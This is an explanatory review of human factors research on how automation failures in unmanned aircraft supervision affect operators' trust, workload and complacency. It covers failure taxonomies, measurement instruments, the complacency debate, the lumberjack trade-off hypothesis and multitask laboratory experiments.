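# Automation failure and its effects on trust, workload and complacency in operators supervising unmanned aircraft

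## The operator's job, the kinds of automation failure, and how trust and workload are measured

An unmanned aircraft, or drone, has no pilot on board. The aircraft, its control station and the radio data link between them form an unmanned aircraft system. Hobbyists steer small drones by hand and by eye. Larger aircraft, which may stay out of sight for hours, mostly fly themselves. Software holds the height, follows the route and raises an alarm when it detects a fault. The operator's work is supervisory control, which means setting goals for the automation, watching it work and intervening when needed. When the automation fails, the operator has to notice, work out what is wrong and take over. Researchers have studied how such failures affect performance and workload, whether long trouble-free spells make people check automation too rarely, and how far trust falls after an error.

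### What the operator does

In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, the human-factors researcher Alan Hobbs traces the operator's supervisory role to the radio link. A command can take about a tenth of a second to reach an aircraft from a nearby ground antenna, and the operator sees the result only after a similar delay on the return. By satellite, the round trip can take a second or more. Even delays of less than a tenth of a second make it harder to keep a moving target centred by hand, and the link sometimes drops out altogether. Nearly all remotely piloted aircraft therefore have enough automation to fly without constant commands.

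*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, divides supervision into planning, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the outcome. Planning a long flight starts with the route and the strength of the radio signal along it. The operator also loads a lost-link procedure, a manoeuvre that the aircraft will fly by itself if contact breaks. The operator has to update this procedure during the flight, sometimes every ten minutes, because a way home that was safe at the start may later lead into a hillside. Meanwhile the operator checks the engine, the power supply and the link, watches for other traffic and talks to air traffic control. The voice channel usually runs through a radio on the aircraft, so losing the link cuts off that channel too, and one pilot quoted by Hobbs had to hunt for the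 controllers' telephone number. On surveillance flights the crew also searches camera images, and this is often a second crew member's job.

The degree of automation is how much of this work the software does by itself. Chen and colleagues reproduce a widely used ten-level scale. At level 1 the human does everything, at level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes in time, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the human. Different functions on the same aircraft can be at different levels. A lost-link procedure has to run near the top of the scale because nobody can reach the aircraft to veto it, while a route change may wait for approval.

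A pilot in a cockpit can hear hail, smell smoke, feel turbulence and see ice on the windshield, while an operator on the ground relies on displays, many of which show plain numbers. Hobbs quotes a pilot whose aircraft had a stuck throttle and kept climbing. The pilot would have felt in a cockpit that the aircraft had not levelled off, but the first sign on the ground was a reading 300 feet above the commanded height. Williams (2008), in *Documentation of Sensory Information in the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, compared the cues available in events such as engine loss, icing and stall, and concluded that operators on the ground have more difficulty recognising and diagnosing them. The senses also reinforce each other. For example, people see a faint flickering light more easily when a sound accompanies it. Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, in *Avoiding automation surprise*, interviewed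 nine pilots of medium and large unmanned aircraft, and those who had worked close to the aircraft said that hearing it had helped them decide what to do.

### What counts as an automation failure

Automation failure here means any occasion when automation does not do what the operator needs, whether it breaks, makes an error or meets a case its designers did not build it for. This definition is wide, and people in the field dispute how wide it should be. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, describes the general understanding as performance below a widely accepted standard or expectation, then asks whose expectation counts and whether the "system" includes the people and the organisation around the machine.

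Hobbs's chapter describes a case that is hard to classify. A crew took off with a valid lost-link procedure and did not update it. For part of the flight, losing the link would have sent the aircraft into terrain on its way to the next waypoint. The link held, and the error was discovered when the next crew took over. No component was faulty, and the automation would have followed its instructions exactly.

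According to Cooke's summary in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Skraaning and Jamieson argue in "The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure" (2023) that a definition of automation failure is too narrow if it covers only faults in the automation itself, and too broad if it covers every human misconception about automation. They propose three classes. An elementary failure is an isolated fault in the automation. A systemic failure arises from how parts interact, as when automation works as designed on false data from a broken sensor. The third class covers breakdowns in the interaction between human and automation. They treat human and organisational slips as separate from all three.

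Their critics mostly accept the broader view but dispute the boundaries between classes. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, sort failures by mechanism instead: basic (hardware), design (the designers' goals or assumptions did not fit the situation), coordination (the operator cannot see, understand or control what the automation is doing) and systemic. They add that operators regard any loss of function as an automation failure, whatever an engineer would call it. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) emphasizes the interface, which may mislead the crew even when the automation performs as designed. Chiou doubts that the classes are mutually exclusive. An operator who does not understand the automation may have had poor training or a display from which nobody could learn, and Chiou would allow several labels for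 one event. The stale lost-link procedure would need several labels. The classes are still useful for comparing experiments because they show which situations participants faced in each study.

What the operator faces also depends on features that cut across all these schemes:

| Contrast | Example | Opposite example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent or announced | The altitude reading freezes and no warning sounds | A generator stops and a caution light comes on |
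| Miss or false alarm | Image software passes over a person in the picture | The software marks a rock as a person |
| One subsystem or several | Automatic camera pointing stops | Camera pointing, fuel balancing and radio tuning stop together |
| Breakdown or case outside the design | An obstacle sensor dies | The sensor works, but the software has no rule for a thin cable |

Whether a failure is silent or announced matters a great deal to operators on the ground. In a review, the American research organisation MITRE divides the response to a failure into three steps, taken from work by Curry and Gai in 1976: detecting it, identifying it and correcting it. A silent failure leaves even the detection to the operator. Grindley and colleagues asked each of their nine pilots to describe one occasion when they had stepped in unprompted, and three described a fault that the system had not yet reported.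 Old or wrong data could look just like good data. When a failure is announced, the operator still has to diagnose it. In the events that began with a system warning, the pilots talked proportionately more about working out the cause while the problem went on.

Laboratory experiments cover only part of this range. Researchers at Beijing Jiaotong University observe in *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance* (2025) that studies look more at whether a failure happens than at how severe it is. Participants typically go straight from monitoring to an emergency, whereas a real crew may do part of the work by hand while the remaining automation keeps running. The Beijing experiment varies severity by switching off the automation of one, two or three tasks. These are still elementary failures in Skraaning and Jamieson's sense, because a function stops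 and the participant takes over. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) reduced the accuracy of each automated task to 70 or 90 per cent, so the fault was again inside the automation. Neither experiment feeds bad data to automation that is working properly. However, in the Southampton interviews by Grindley and colleagues, the most common system-reported event, accounting for four cases out of nine, was a faulty air data sensor, which supplies the automation with airspeed and height.

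Some evidence suggests that operators respond differently to different kinds of failure. Cooke describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues (2021) in which teams of three photographed targets from a simulated unmanned aircraft. One member of each team was a confederate posing as an artificial teammate. When part of the display failed, the two real participants worked around it by passing each other the missing information. When the artificial teammate misunderstood them, they repeated the request, and in many cases gave up and went on to the next target without a photograph. Some thought they must be at fault, because the machine ought to know the task better than a newcomer. The two failures differed in more than their type, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause of the different responses, but results from one kind of failure may not apply to another.

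### Trust, dependence and the related terms

Trust is the operator's attitude that the automation will help reach a goal in an uncertain situation, a definition that Ranes and colleagues take from Lee and See (2004). Suppose an unmanned aircraft is searching hills for a missing walker, and software marks anything in the video that looks like a person. The operator's trust is the expectation that the software will mark the walker if the camera passes over them. Calibration is how closely that expectation matches the software's reliability, which is the share of cases it handles correctly.

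Dependence is the general term for the behaviour of using or accepting automation, such as letting software screen the video. It has two forms. Compliance is acting on an alert when it occurs, as when an operator swings the camera back after a mark appears. Reliance is leaving the raw data unchecked when there is no alert, as when an operator answers the radio and leaves the video unwatched because no mark has appeared. Ranes and colleagues use these words differently: in their experiment, compliance is switching automation on after a prompt, delegation is switching it on without one, and reliance is the total time it stays on.

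Misuse is relying on automation more than its performance justifies, for instance by not watching the video over dense woodland, where the software performs badly. Disuse is failing to use automation that would help. A pilot in Hobbs's chapter came close to disuse. The aircraft kept turning for home when it briefly lost its link, so the pilot set the timer that triggers the lost-link procedure to slightly less than the length of the mission.

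Complacency means checking automation less often than a stated standard requires, so that failures are missed or noticed late. For example, an operator is complacent if the search procedure calls for a look at the raw video every thirty seconds and they look every three minutes. Without the procedure, we couldn't judge whether the operator was complacent, since someone with other duties may be right to look rarely. Some writers, including Ranes and colleagues, use the word to mean excessive trust, which makes complacency an attitude and harder to separate from trust, its supposed cause.

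Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited mental capacity. It rises, for example, when the link weakens just as a controller calls and a marker appears on the video. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, an operator may know that the battery is at 40 per cent, that the wind has turned against the aircraft, and that it will not get home unless it leaves the search area now.

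### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Several experiments use NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, now in a second version called MATB-II, in place of a control station. It puts four tasks on one screen. The details here come from the Beijing experiment, which used six-minute trials.

- **System monitoring.** The participant watches two lights and four gauges. When the green light goes out, the red one comes on or a gauge drifts to an extreme, the participant has ten seconds to click on it. There are 33 such events in a trial.
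- **Communications.** Spoken messages arrive, nine for the participant's own call sign and eight as distractors. After a genuine call the participant selects one of four radios and sets the frequency.
- **Resource management.** The participant opens and closes eight pumps to hold two main fuel tanks at a target level. Every minute three pumps fail at random for fifteen seconds.
- **Tracking.** A crosshair drifts, and the participant uses a joystick to keep it on a target. The program records the deviation every second.

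Software can take over any of these tasks, and the experimenter can schedule its failures. In the Beijing study, participants always did the tracking by hand, while automation handled the other tasks except during one-minute failures. The US Army version that Ranes and colleagues used lets the participant switch automation on or off for all four tasks.

The Beijing researchers used interviews and published analyses to match the tasks to the work of unmanned aircraft operators, which includes handling alarms and parameter changes, precise manual work, and distributing energy or hydraulic power. The tracking task matches least well, because the delay in the radio link keeps most operators of large aircraft from steering by hand. The task battery also has no image search, no lost link and nothing that can crash. It is useful for studying how a failure in one task disturbs another, but much less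 so for studying how an experienced crew would diagnose a fault.

### How researchers measure trust, workload and attention

Researchers cannot observe trust, workload or situation awareness directly. Chiou distinguishes defining such a concept from making it measurable, and notes that researchers infer it from other things, often incompletely. Each common instrument leaves out something different.

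Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, participants rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. In the Beijing version, each item has 21 points, so totals run from 6 to 126. When automation fails for one minute of a six-minute trial, a single rating at the end blends that minute with five minutes of normal running, so a short, severe peak may hardly show. Ranes and colleagues instead had participants move a slider several times during each trial, which catches more of the peaks but adds another interruption.

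The standard trust questionnaire is the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. It has twelve statements, some about trust and some about distrust, each rated from 1 to 7, so totals range from 12 to 84. Researchers often pair it with a separate questionnaire, taken before the experiment, on a person's general readiness to trust machines. A total score cannot show which of several automated functions the person has stopped trusting. It also doesn't measure calibration, which is how well trust matches the automation's reliability. A score of 60 might be too high for an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time but reasonable for one that is right 90 per cent. Reported trust also may not predict use, as Ranes and colleagues found with Army aviators.

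In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter stops the simulation without warning, blanks every display and asks the operator what was happening. The Beijing team froze each trial once and drew its questions at random from a set of eight. The answers are harder to embellish than a self-rating, but they cover only one instant and depend on memory. An operator who does not remember the fuel level but knows exactly where to find it scores badly, though in flight a glance would be enough. The method is confined to simulators because nobody can blank the displays during a real flight.

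Eye tracking records where a person looks, for how long and in what order, without interrupting them. It comes closest to a direct check on complacency, if the researcher has stated how often a competent operator should look. Grindley and colleagues cite Tvaryanas (2004), who used this method and found that operators scanned engine instruments less when they had no sound or other non-visual cue from the engine. But people can look at a frozen number without noticing that it has frozen, and eye tracking doesn't record what they hear. The equipment can also fail. The Beijing team dropped one of its twenty participants because the eye data were too patchy.

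Behavioural measures, taken from the simulator's log, include how often a person acts on an alert, how long the automation stays on, and how quickly the person takes over after a failure. They record dependence directly, without a questionnaire, but don't show the reason for it. Someone may hand a task to the software out of trust, or because another task has become urgent. Some of the pilots in the Southampton interviews had no means of flying the aircraft by hand, so a log of their flights would show complete dependence whatever they thought of the automation.

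## Theories of complacency and of why more automation can make failures worse

An operator who has supervised reliable automation for months may rarely check it and may miss a failure when it occurs. In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on this pattern and proposed a model that attributes it to how people divide their attention. Critics have questioned whether such an operator is doing anything wrong, and whether the word "complacency" explains anything. According to a related theory, the more of a task automation does, the more harm its failures cause.

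### How attention drifts away from reliable automation

Parasuraman and Manzey's model begins with competing tasks. Suppose an operator running a search has to scan the video, answer the radio and watch the engine readings, which software also monitors. Nobody can attend fully to all three. The video and the radio need a person, but the software has monitored the engine correctly for weeks, so the operator's attention shifts from the engine to the other two tasks, often without a deliberate decision. One day the oil pressure falls, the software fails to report it, and the operator misses it while watching the video.

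This drift becomes a habit because ignoring the engine display improves the search a little and, as long as the engine keeps running, brings no penalty. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this with what other psychologists had called learned carelessness. When the operator notices a failure, trust falls and checking increases, at least for a while. But reliable automation rarely fails, so the habit has a long time to grow between failures.

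The model also covers an operator who glances at the oil pressure on schedule but doesn't take in the number. Parasuraman and Manzey also use it to explain automation bias, in which people follow an aid's wrong advice even though they have data that contradicts it.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that practice does not remove complacency and that both experts and novices show it. Some of the experiments they reviewed had tested pilots and air traffic controllers. The model gives a reason to expect this result, because practising with automation that works adds to the trouble-free experience that builds complacency. Expertise helps an operator interpret a falling oil pressure only after the operator has looked at it. Their conclusion concerns ordinary practice, not training in which instructors deliberately make the automation fail.

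*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a neural network model of an operator, in which simple units change their connections with experience. The model reproduces the basic complacency effect, along with the effects of varying the automation's reliability, making the task more complex and handing control back to the operator from time to time. If a network can learn to neglect an automated task, neglect in a person need not be a sign of smugness or poor character.

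Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the risk of complacency is greatest when the operator is busy. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, for instance, people caught failures well when the automated task was the only one they had. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, attribute the risk to quiet periods instead. According to their Malleable Attentional Resources Theory, a person's capacity for attention shrinks when there is little to do. An operator in the fifth hour of an uneventful flight would then have less attention available when a failure suddenly demands a great deal of it. Both explanations predict a slow response to failure, but Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation favours taking tasks away from the operator, while Young and Stanton's favours leaving the operator enough to do.

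### When a look is worth its cost

Ten years before the attention model appeared, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Even an operator who divides their attention perfectly among several displays will leave each one unwatched part of the time, and some failures will happen then. Moray and Inagaki would call an operator complacent only for checking less often than the best possible strategy requires. *Complacency*, a discussion of the term by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

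A simple rule shows what such a standard involves. Let *p* be the probability that the automation has failed without reporting it, *M* the cost of missing that failure, and *c* the cost of a look, which is mostly the harm done to other tasks in the meantime. If a look is certain to reveal the failure, it pays when

*p* × *M* > *c*.

Suppose a miss carries a penalty of 500 units and a look carries a penalty of 1. Looking is then worthwhile only if the probability of failure is above 1/500, or 0.002. The first two rows of the table apply this rule to probabilities on either side of that threshold, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

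| Situation | Probability of failure | Expected loss that a look prevents | Cost of a look | Does looking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very reliable automation | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| Less reliable automation | 0.01 | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Less reliable automation, and a glance reveals the failure one time in ten | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| Less reliable automation, while another task is urgent | 0.01 | 5 | 10 | No |

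Over 10,000 occasions, the very reliable automation would fail about ten times. An operator who never looked would miss all ten failures, at a total cost of 5,000, while looking every time would cost 10,000. Never looking is therefore the better strategy, but an investigator examining one of the ten misses would probably attribute it to complacency. The third row matters for unmanned aircraft because a frozen reading can look just like a good one. If glances seldom reveal the fault, telling operators to glance more often is poor advice, and the money would be better spent on improving the display.

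The rule assumes that operators know *p*, but they have to estimate it from experience. If the failure probability is 0.01, about 37 per cent of operators (0.99 to the power of 100) would find no failures in 100 checks, and so would have no evidence that checking was worthwhile. They might stop checking, which would be a mistake but hardly a careless one. The same trouble-free experience that builds a habit in the attention model also gives these operators misleading evidence about *p*.

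People can also disagree about how bad a miss would be. If the aircraft might come down on houses, someone could reasonably set *M* at 500,000, and looking would be worthwhile at a probability of two in a million. The operator, the employer and the people under the flight path may all choose different values of *M*. A written procedure, such as the thirty-second rule for checking raw video, doesn't settle the disagreement, because whoever wrote it may never have weighed these consequences.

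*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts to set a proper standard for monitoring in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. Unlike in the simple rule above, the best strategy in this model is the same however reliable the automation is, so the answer evidently depends on how one sets the penalties. In data from earlier experiments, the model showed that participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently. This looks like complacency, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should get worse with trouble-free experience. They may have been learning how to divide their attention.

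### The dispute over the word "complacency"

Moray and Inagaki wanted a stricter test for complacency, while others doubted that the concept was worth keeping. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a folk model, a common-sense explanation that passes for a scientific one. They made three criticisms of such models in human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

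The first criticism is that a folk model replaces one label with another. Saying that an operator missed the falling oil pressure because of complacency adds little to saying that the operator did not check it. A more useful account would break the event into measurable factors, such as how often the operator looked, what else needed attention at the time and how the software had performed before.

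They also argue that nothing could prove complacency wrong as an explanation. An investigator infers complacency from the operator's missing a failure, then uses it to explain why the operator missed the failure. If records show that the operator did look at the display, the investigator can still say the operator looked complacently.

Dekker and Hollnagel also complain that people apply folk models to situations the models weren't designed for. Aerossurance gives an example from the railways, where British investigators examined accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005. They listed "complacency and over familiarity" in 75 per cent of cases, more often than any other factor in their classification. These workers were walking beside running trains, not monitoring automation. Aerossurance suggests that "complacency" may have been a convenient label. It also cites Gareth Lock's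 observation that a widely used scheme for classifying human error in accidents lists complacency without defining it.

Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to the characteristics of performance. In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended situation awareness, workload and trust, three concepts that the critics had put in the same class. They pointed to a large body of experiments on each, and argued that researchers can measure the concepts through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires and can build computational models of them. They answered the charge of relabelling by arguing that the concepts are distinct from performance itself. They also argued that evidence could refute claims about the concepts.

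This is a good defence of studying workload and trust, but it supports complacency less directly, because complacency is not among the three concepts. The attention model gives complacency more support, since it breaks it into steps and makes testable predictions, such as that the effect will shrink when competing tasks are removed. Researchers can also avoid the circular reasoning by using eye tracking to measure operators' checking separately from the failures they miss. However, few accident investigators have eye-tracking records, and much of Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism still applies to how accident reports use the word "complacency".

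The dispute is unresolved. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extended the criticism to the whole field, which they say treats people as unreliable machine parts and their variability as a defect. They argue that systems work largely because people adjust to conditions that designers did not foresee. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) faulted two other critics, de Winter and Eisma, for citing the 2004 paper against situation awareness, and stated that the 2008 reply had thoroughly debunked that paper. This overstates what the reply achieved, because showing that researchers can measure a concept does not show that it explains any particular accident.

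### The trade-off hypothesis

Theories of complacency mostly concern how reliable the automation is, but how much of the task it does may matter as well. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with its human operator. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including abnormal conditions. The operator must then take over when the work is hardest, with little recent practice at it.

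Christopher Wickens and his colleagues turned a related idea into a testable hypothesis, which they call the lumberjack effect after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. They propose that a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload more when the automation works, but harms performance more when it fails.

The degree of automation, as the term is used here, rises when automation helps at a later stage of a task or does more at a given stage (a higher level). Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, illustrates this with a collision-avoidance aid. At an early stage, the aid helps the pilot assess the situation by showing all nearby traffic or, at a higher level, only the aircraft most likely to be a threat. At a later stage, it helps the pilot decide what to do by suggesting a climb or a left turn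 or, at a higher level, by ordering a climb.

Wickens gives several reasons why a failure should do more harm when more of the task is automated. Operators look less at a process that automation is handling, so they notice trouble later. They also understand the process less well, partly because people remember what they have done themselves better than what they have watched, and partly because much automation does not show what it is doing or why. Their manual skills also fade over the years. Wickens expects operators to respond especially poorly to the first failure, because they have no reason to anticipate it.

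The main evidence that more automation can make failures worse is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled the results of 18 studies. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, reports that each study had to vary the degree of automation, measure performance on the automated task, and measure performance after an unexpected failure, situation awareness before one, or both. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but performance after a failure and situation awareness got worse. These declines were most likely where automation went beyond helping people understand a situation and began to choose the action.

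All four trends fit the hypothesis, but the evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the trends. Wickens says that the loss of situation awareness was statistically significant but weak, and that its correlation with the degree of automation may not be causal. The sample also included few studies of professional operators in realistic settings, because few existed in 2013. One study in the sample, Calhoun and colleagues' work on route planning for unmanned aircraft, contradicted the hypothesis.

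In an experiment with a simulated robotic arm, an autopilot gave the best routine performance but the worst results when its coordinates were wrong. Participants had the difficult task of steering the arm past hazards to a target using three camera views. They steered by hand without aid, by hand with an orange line on the screen showing the right path, or with an autopilot that followed the line for them. After several hours of practice with perfect automation and six more trouble-free trials, the coordinates in the seventh trial were wrong, so the line led into a table. The warning of nearby hazards also failed. The line alone improved on manual control and did little harm when it was wrong.

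Wickens and his colleagues used a model of where people look to explain how much performance fell when the autopilot failed. In this model, operators look at a display more often if it stands out, if they expect something to happen there and if the information is valuable, and less often if it takes effort to reach. Expectation, value and effort are similar to *p*, *M* and *c* in the rule for optimal checking. Months of reliable automation lower the expectation, so the model predicts that operators will look less often, without assuming anything about their character.

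If operators cope badly with failures because they have lost track of the situation, a better view of it should help. Wickens describes an experiment in which 48 people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that recommended ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft. After a run of good advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have caused a second conflict. Performance fell sharply at this first failure, but much less for participants who also had a side view showing the aircraft's heights. Those participants also knew more about the traffic when questioned. This supports Wickens's explanation but does not fully test the trade-off, because the experiment did not include the failure of an aid that automated less of the task.

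### The search for the trade-off in realistic work

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubted that these results would carry over to professionals at work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the hypothesis with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The operators ran test procedures on a pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. With more automation, they performed no worse when a valve failed to close, and their situation awareness was better. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

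Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The procedure system never failed. The valve did, and an aid designed for managing faults may well help with a faulty valve. The hypothesis concerns what happens when the aid itself stops or gives wrong advice.
- The measure of situation awareness asked which plant readings were important, rather than what those readings were at the time. A well-trained operator could answer from general knowledge.
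- The operators' own ratings did show the predicted problem of falling out of touch with the process as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference.
- Nobody measured routine performance, so the study could not compare it with performance in a failure.

The objection about the valve is the most serious. On an unmanned aircraft, the same distinction separates an engine that stops while the autopilot keeps flying from an autopilot that follows a wrong height. More automation could easily help with the stopped engine and do harm with the wrong height. The nuclear experiment provides useful evidence about the first kind of event but little about the second, and Wickens and colleagues call the question open for complex work settings.

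Balfe's study of railway signalling, *Impact of Automation*, found that perceived workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted running, and that performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. This is good evidence that automation can help when train service is disrupted, but weaker evidence about what happens when the automation itself fails.

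Jamieson and Skraaning's scepticism rests on simulator studies going back to 1997, most of them run at a research laboratory in Norway, which they list in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In a separate reply to another critic, they report that human factors models had been of little use for predicting results in twenty years of such work. They would rather build knowledge from prototypes and realistic trials than from general models. They have since examined accidents in commercial aviation to work out what experimenters should count as an automation failure, and this work produced the classes of failure that Cooke, Chiou and others dispute. The argument over the valve suggests they needed to do this because two groups can run sound experiments on "automation failure" and get opposite results if they make different things fail.

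### Slower takeovers in simulated air traffic control

A larger laboratory study avoids several of these problems, though its participants were students. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students control simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. Their main task was to find pairs of aircraft that would pass too close to each other and move one of them up. Half the participants had lower-degree automation, which highlighted every pair at the same height on converging paths but left them to judge which pairs were in real danger. The other half had higher-degree automation, which resolved the conflicts by itself. In both groups the automation silently failed on six of thirty conflicts, and participants then had to "return to manual" by doing the failed task themselves.

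Participants with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the automation missed, but they did not miss significantly more of them. They trusted the automation more, and their workload was slightly lower, though the difference in workload could have been due to chance. The study thus supports only the part of the trade-off in which more automation makes failures worse, and only for response speed. It did not measure situation awareness or routine conflict detection.

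Every three minutes the simulation paused and participants rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues checked whether the ratings before each failure predicted how participants responded to it. When workload was one point above a person's own average, the odds that they would resolve the missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. An extra point of fatigue cut the odds by a factor of 1.40. People who were more tired than the rest of the group also did worse. None of the ratings predicted how fast people responded when the two groups were analyzed together, and the degree of automation did not reliably change these relationships.

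The workload result fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which the operator is busy, better than Young and Stanton's, in which the operator is idle. It held even among participants whose automation resolved conflicts by itself, for whom too little work should have been the greater danger. But a student who handles a steady flow of aircraft for half an hour is never as idle as an operator on a long surveillance flight, so the experiment hardly tests the effects of boredom. The automation also failed about once every fifteen minutes, so checking it was clearly worthwhile, and participants had little chance to experience the long trouble-free period that the attention model describes.

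When people's trust rose a point above their own average, their odds of catching the conflict that the automation missed went up by a factor of 1.36. If complacency were simply too much trust, the odds should have gone down. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that higher trust may have reflected better calibration, meaning a more accurate sense of what the automation would and would not do. In their earlier experiment, with 102 participants and the same high-degree automation, people took over more slowly as their trust rose, especially those who trusted the automation most to begin with. The new study did not reproduce that result or the earlier one on fatigue, although it used the same student population and simulation.

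## Laboratory multitask experiments on automation that fails

In 1989 Thackray and Touchstone made an early, unsuccessful attempt to produce complacency in the laboratory. They gave people a simulated air traffic control task with an automated aid that advised them on possible collisions. The aid failed twice in a two-hour session, once early and once late. Prinzel (2002) reports in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* that participants responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second, when complacency should have made them slower still. Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues suspected the session had been too short and participants had too little else to do. They designed an experiment in which people did several tasks at once, and most later laboratory work on the subject has followed that pattern.

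### Constant and alternating reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants performed tracking and fuel management tasks manually. A third task, system monitoring, was automated to detect and correct malfunctions. When the automation missed a malfunction, the participant had to catch it.

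For one group of participants, the automation detected 14 of every 16 malfunctions (87.5 per cent) throughout. For a second group, it consistently detected 9 of every 16 (56.25 per cent). For a third, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, participants with constant reliability caught about a third of the malfunctions that the automation missed, while those with alternating reliability caught about four-fifths.

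The alternating automation averaged about 72 per cent reliability, between the two constant levels, so average reliability cannot explain the difference. It also mattered little whether the alternating group began with the more reliable or the less reliable automation. According to Prinzel, Parasuraman's team concluded that complacency came from the automation's consistency.

The result for the constant, poor automation is the hardest to explain. It left participants 7 malfunctions in 16 to catch, against 2 in 16 for the better automation. These participants therefore had more reason to check the gauges, and plenty of evidence that checking was worthwhile, yet they did no better. The attention model, in which neglect grows because failures are rare, does not obviously predict this either. Prinzel suggests that people form an impression of a device when they first meet it and don't reconsider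 it while the device keeps behaving in the same way. A change every ten minutes might prompt them to think again. This is plausible, but the detection scores do not measure participants' impressions of the automation.

Participants detected malfunctions well when system monitoring was their only task, regardless of the automation's reliability, so the malfunctions were not simply hard to see. But this result doesn't show whether participants who also had to manage tracking and fuel had slipped into a bad habit or had decided that those tasks deserved more attention. The experiment counted detections but not how often participants looked at the monitoring display, so under a strict definition of complacency, it shows the expected consequence but not complacency itself.

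Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman repeated the comparison in 1997 with the monitoring task moved to the centre of the screen. If people had missed malfunctions because the gauges were off to one side, the move should have helped. According to Prinzel, participants still monitored poorly when reliability was constant and well when it varied. Singh and colleagues left out the condition with constant low reliability because earlier participants had monitored equally badly at both constant reliability levels.

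Prinzel's own experiment examined self-efficacy, meaning people's confidence in their ability to monitor. Greater confidence reduced the potential for complacency, but it also limited how people used automation to manage their workload and increased other hazardous states of awareness, such as daydreaming and fixating on one thing. It is therefore uncertain whether choosing confident monitors would help.

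### When automation fails only once or twice

Even the more reliable automation in the 1993 study missed one malfunction in eight, a rate that would be alarming on a real aircraft. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) reduced the failures to one per session. People with other tasks were less likely to catch the failure than people who only monitored, and a failure late in the session was more likely to be missed than an early one.

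The late misses look like a vigilance decrement, a decline in detection the longer a person watches. They also look like complacency, since a late failure follows a longer trouble-free period. The two explanations are difficult to separate in this design because tiredness and trouble-free experience both increase with time. The design also needs many participants, because a person who encounters one failure shows only whether they detected it, whereas each participant in the 1993 study provided a detection rate.

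In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people spent 40 minutes supervising three search feeds that software was also checking. The software made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34 per cent of participants identified the miss, while 67 per cent identified the false alarm. An operator can examine and reject a false alarm on the screen, but can find a miss only by checking a feed that seems to need no checking. However, each type of error occurred only once, so some of the difference may have arisen because one was easier to see or came at a quieter moment.

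Participants' trust in the automation rose if they did not detect its failures and fell if they did. All of them had supervised equally reliable automation, so reliability cannot explain the difference in trust. To someone who overlooks a miss, the automation appears to have worked perfectly. Experience therefore may not correct excessive trust, because the people who most need correcting did not notice the error.

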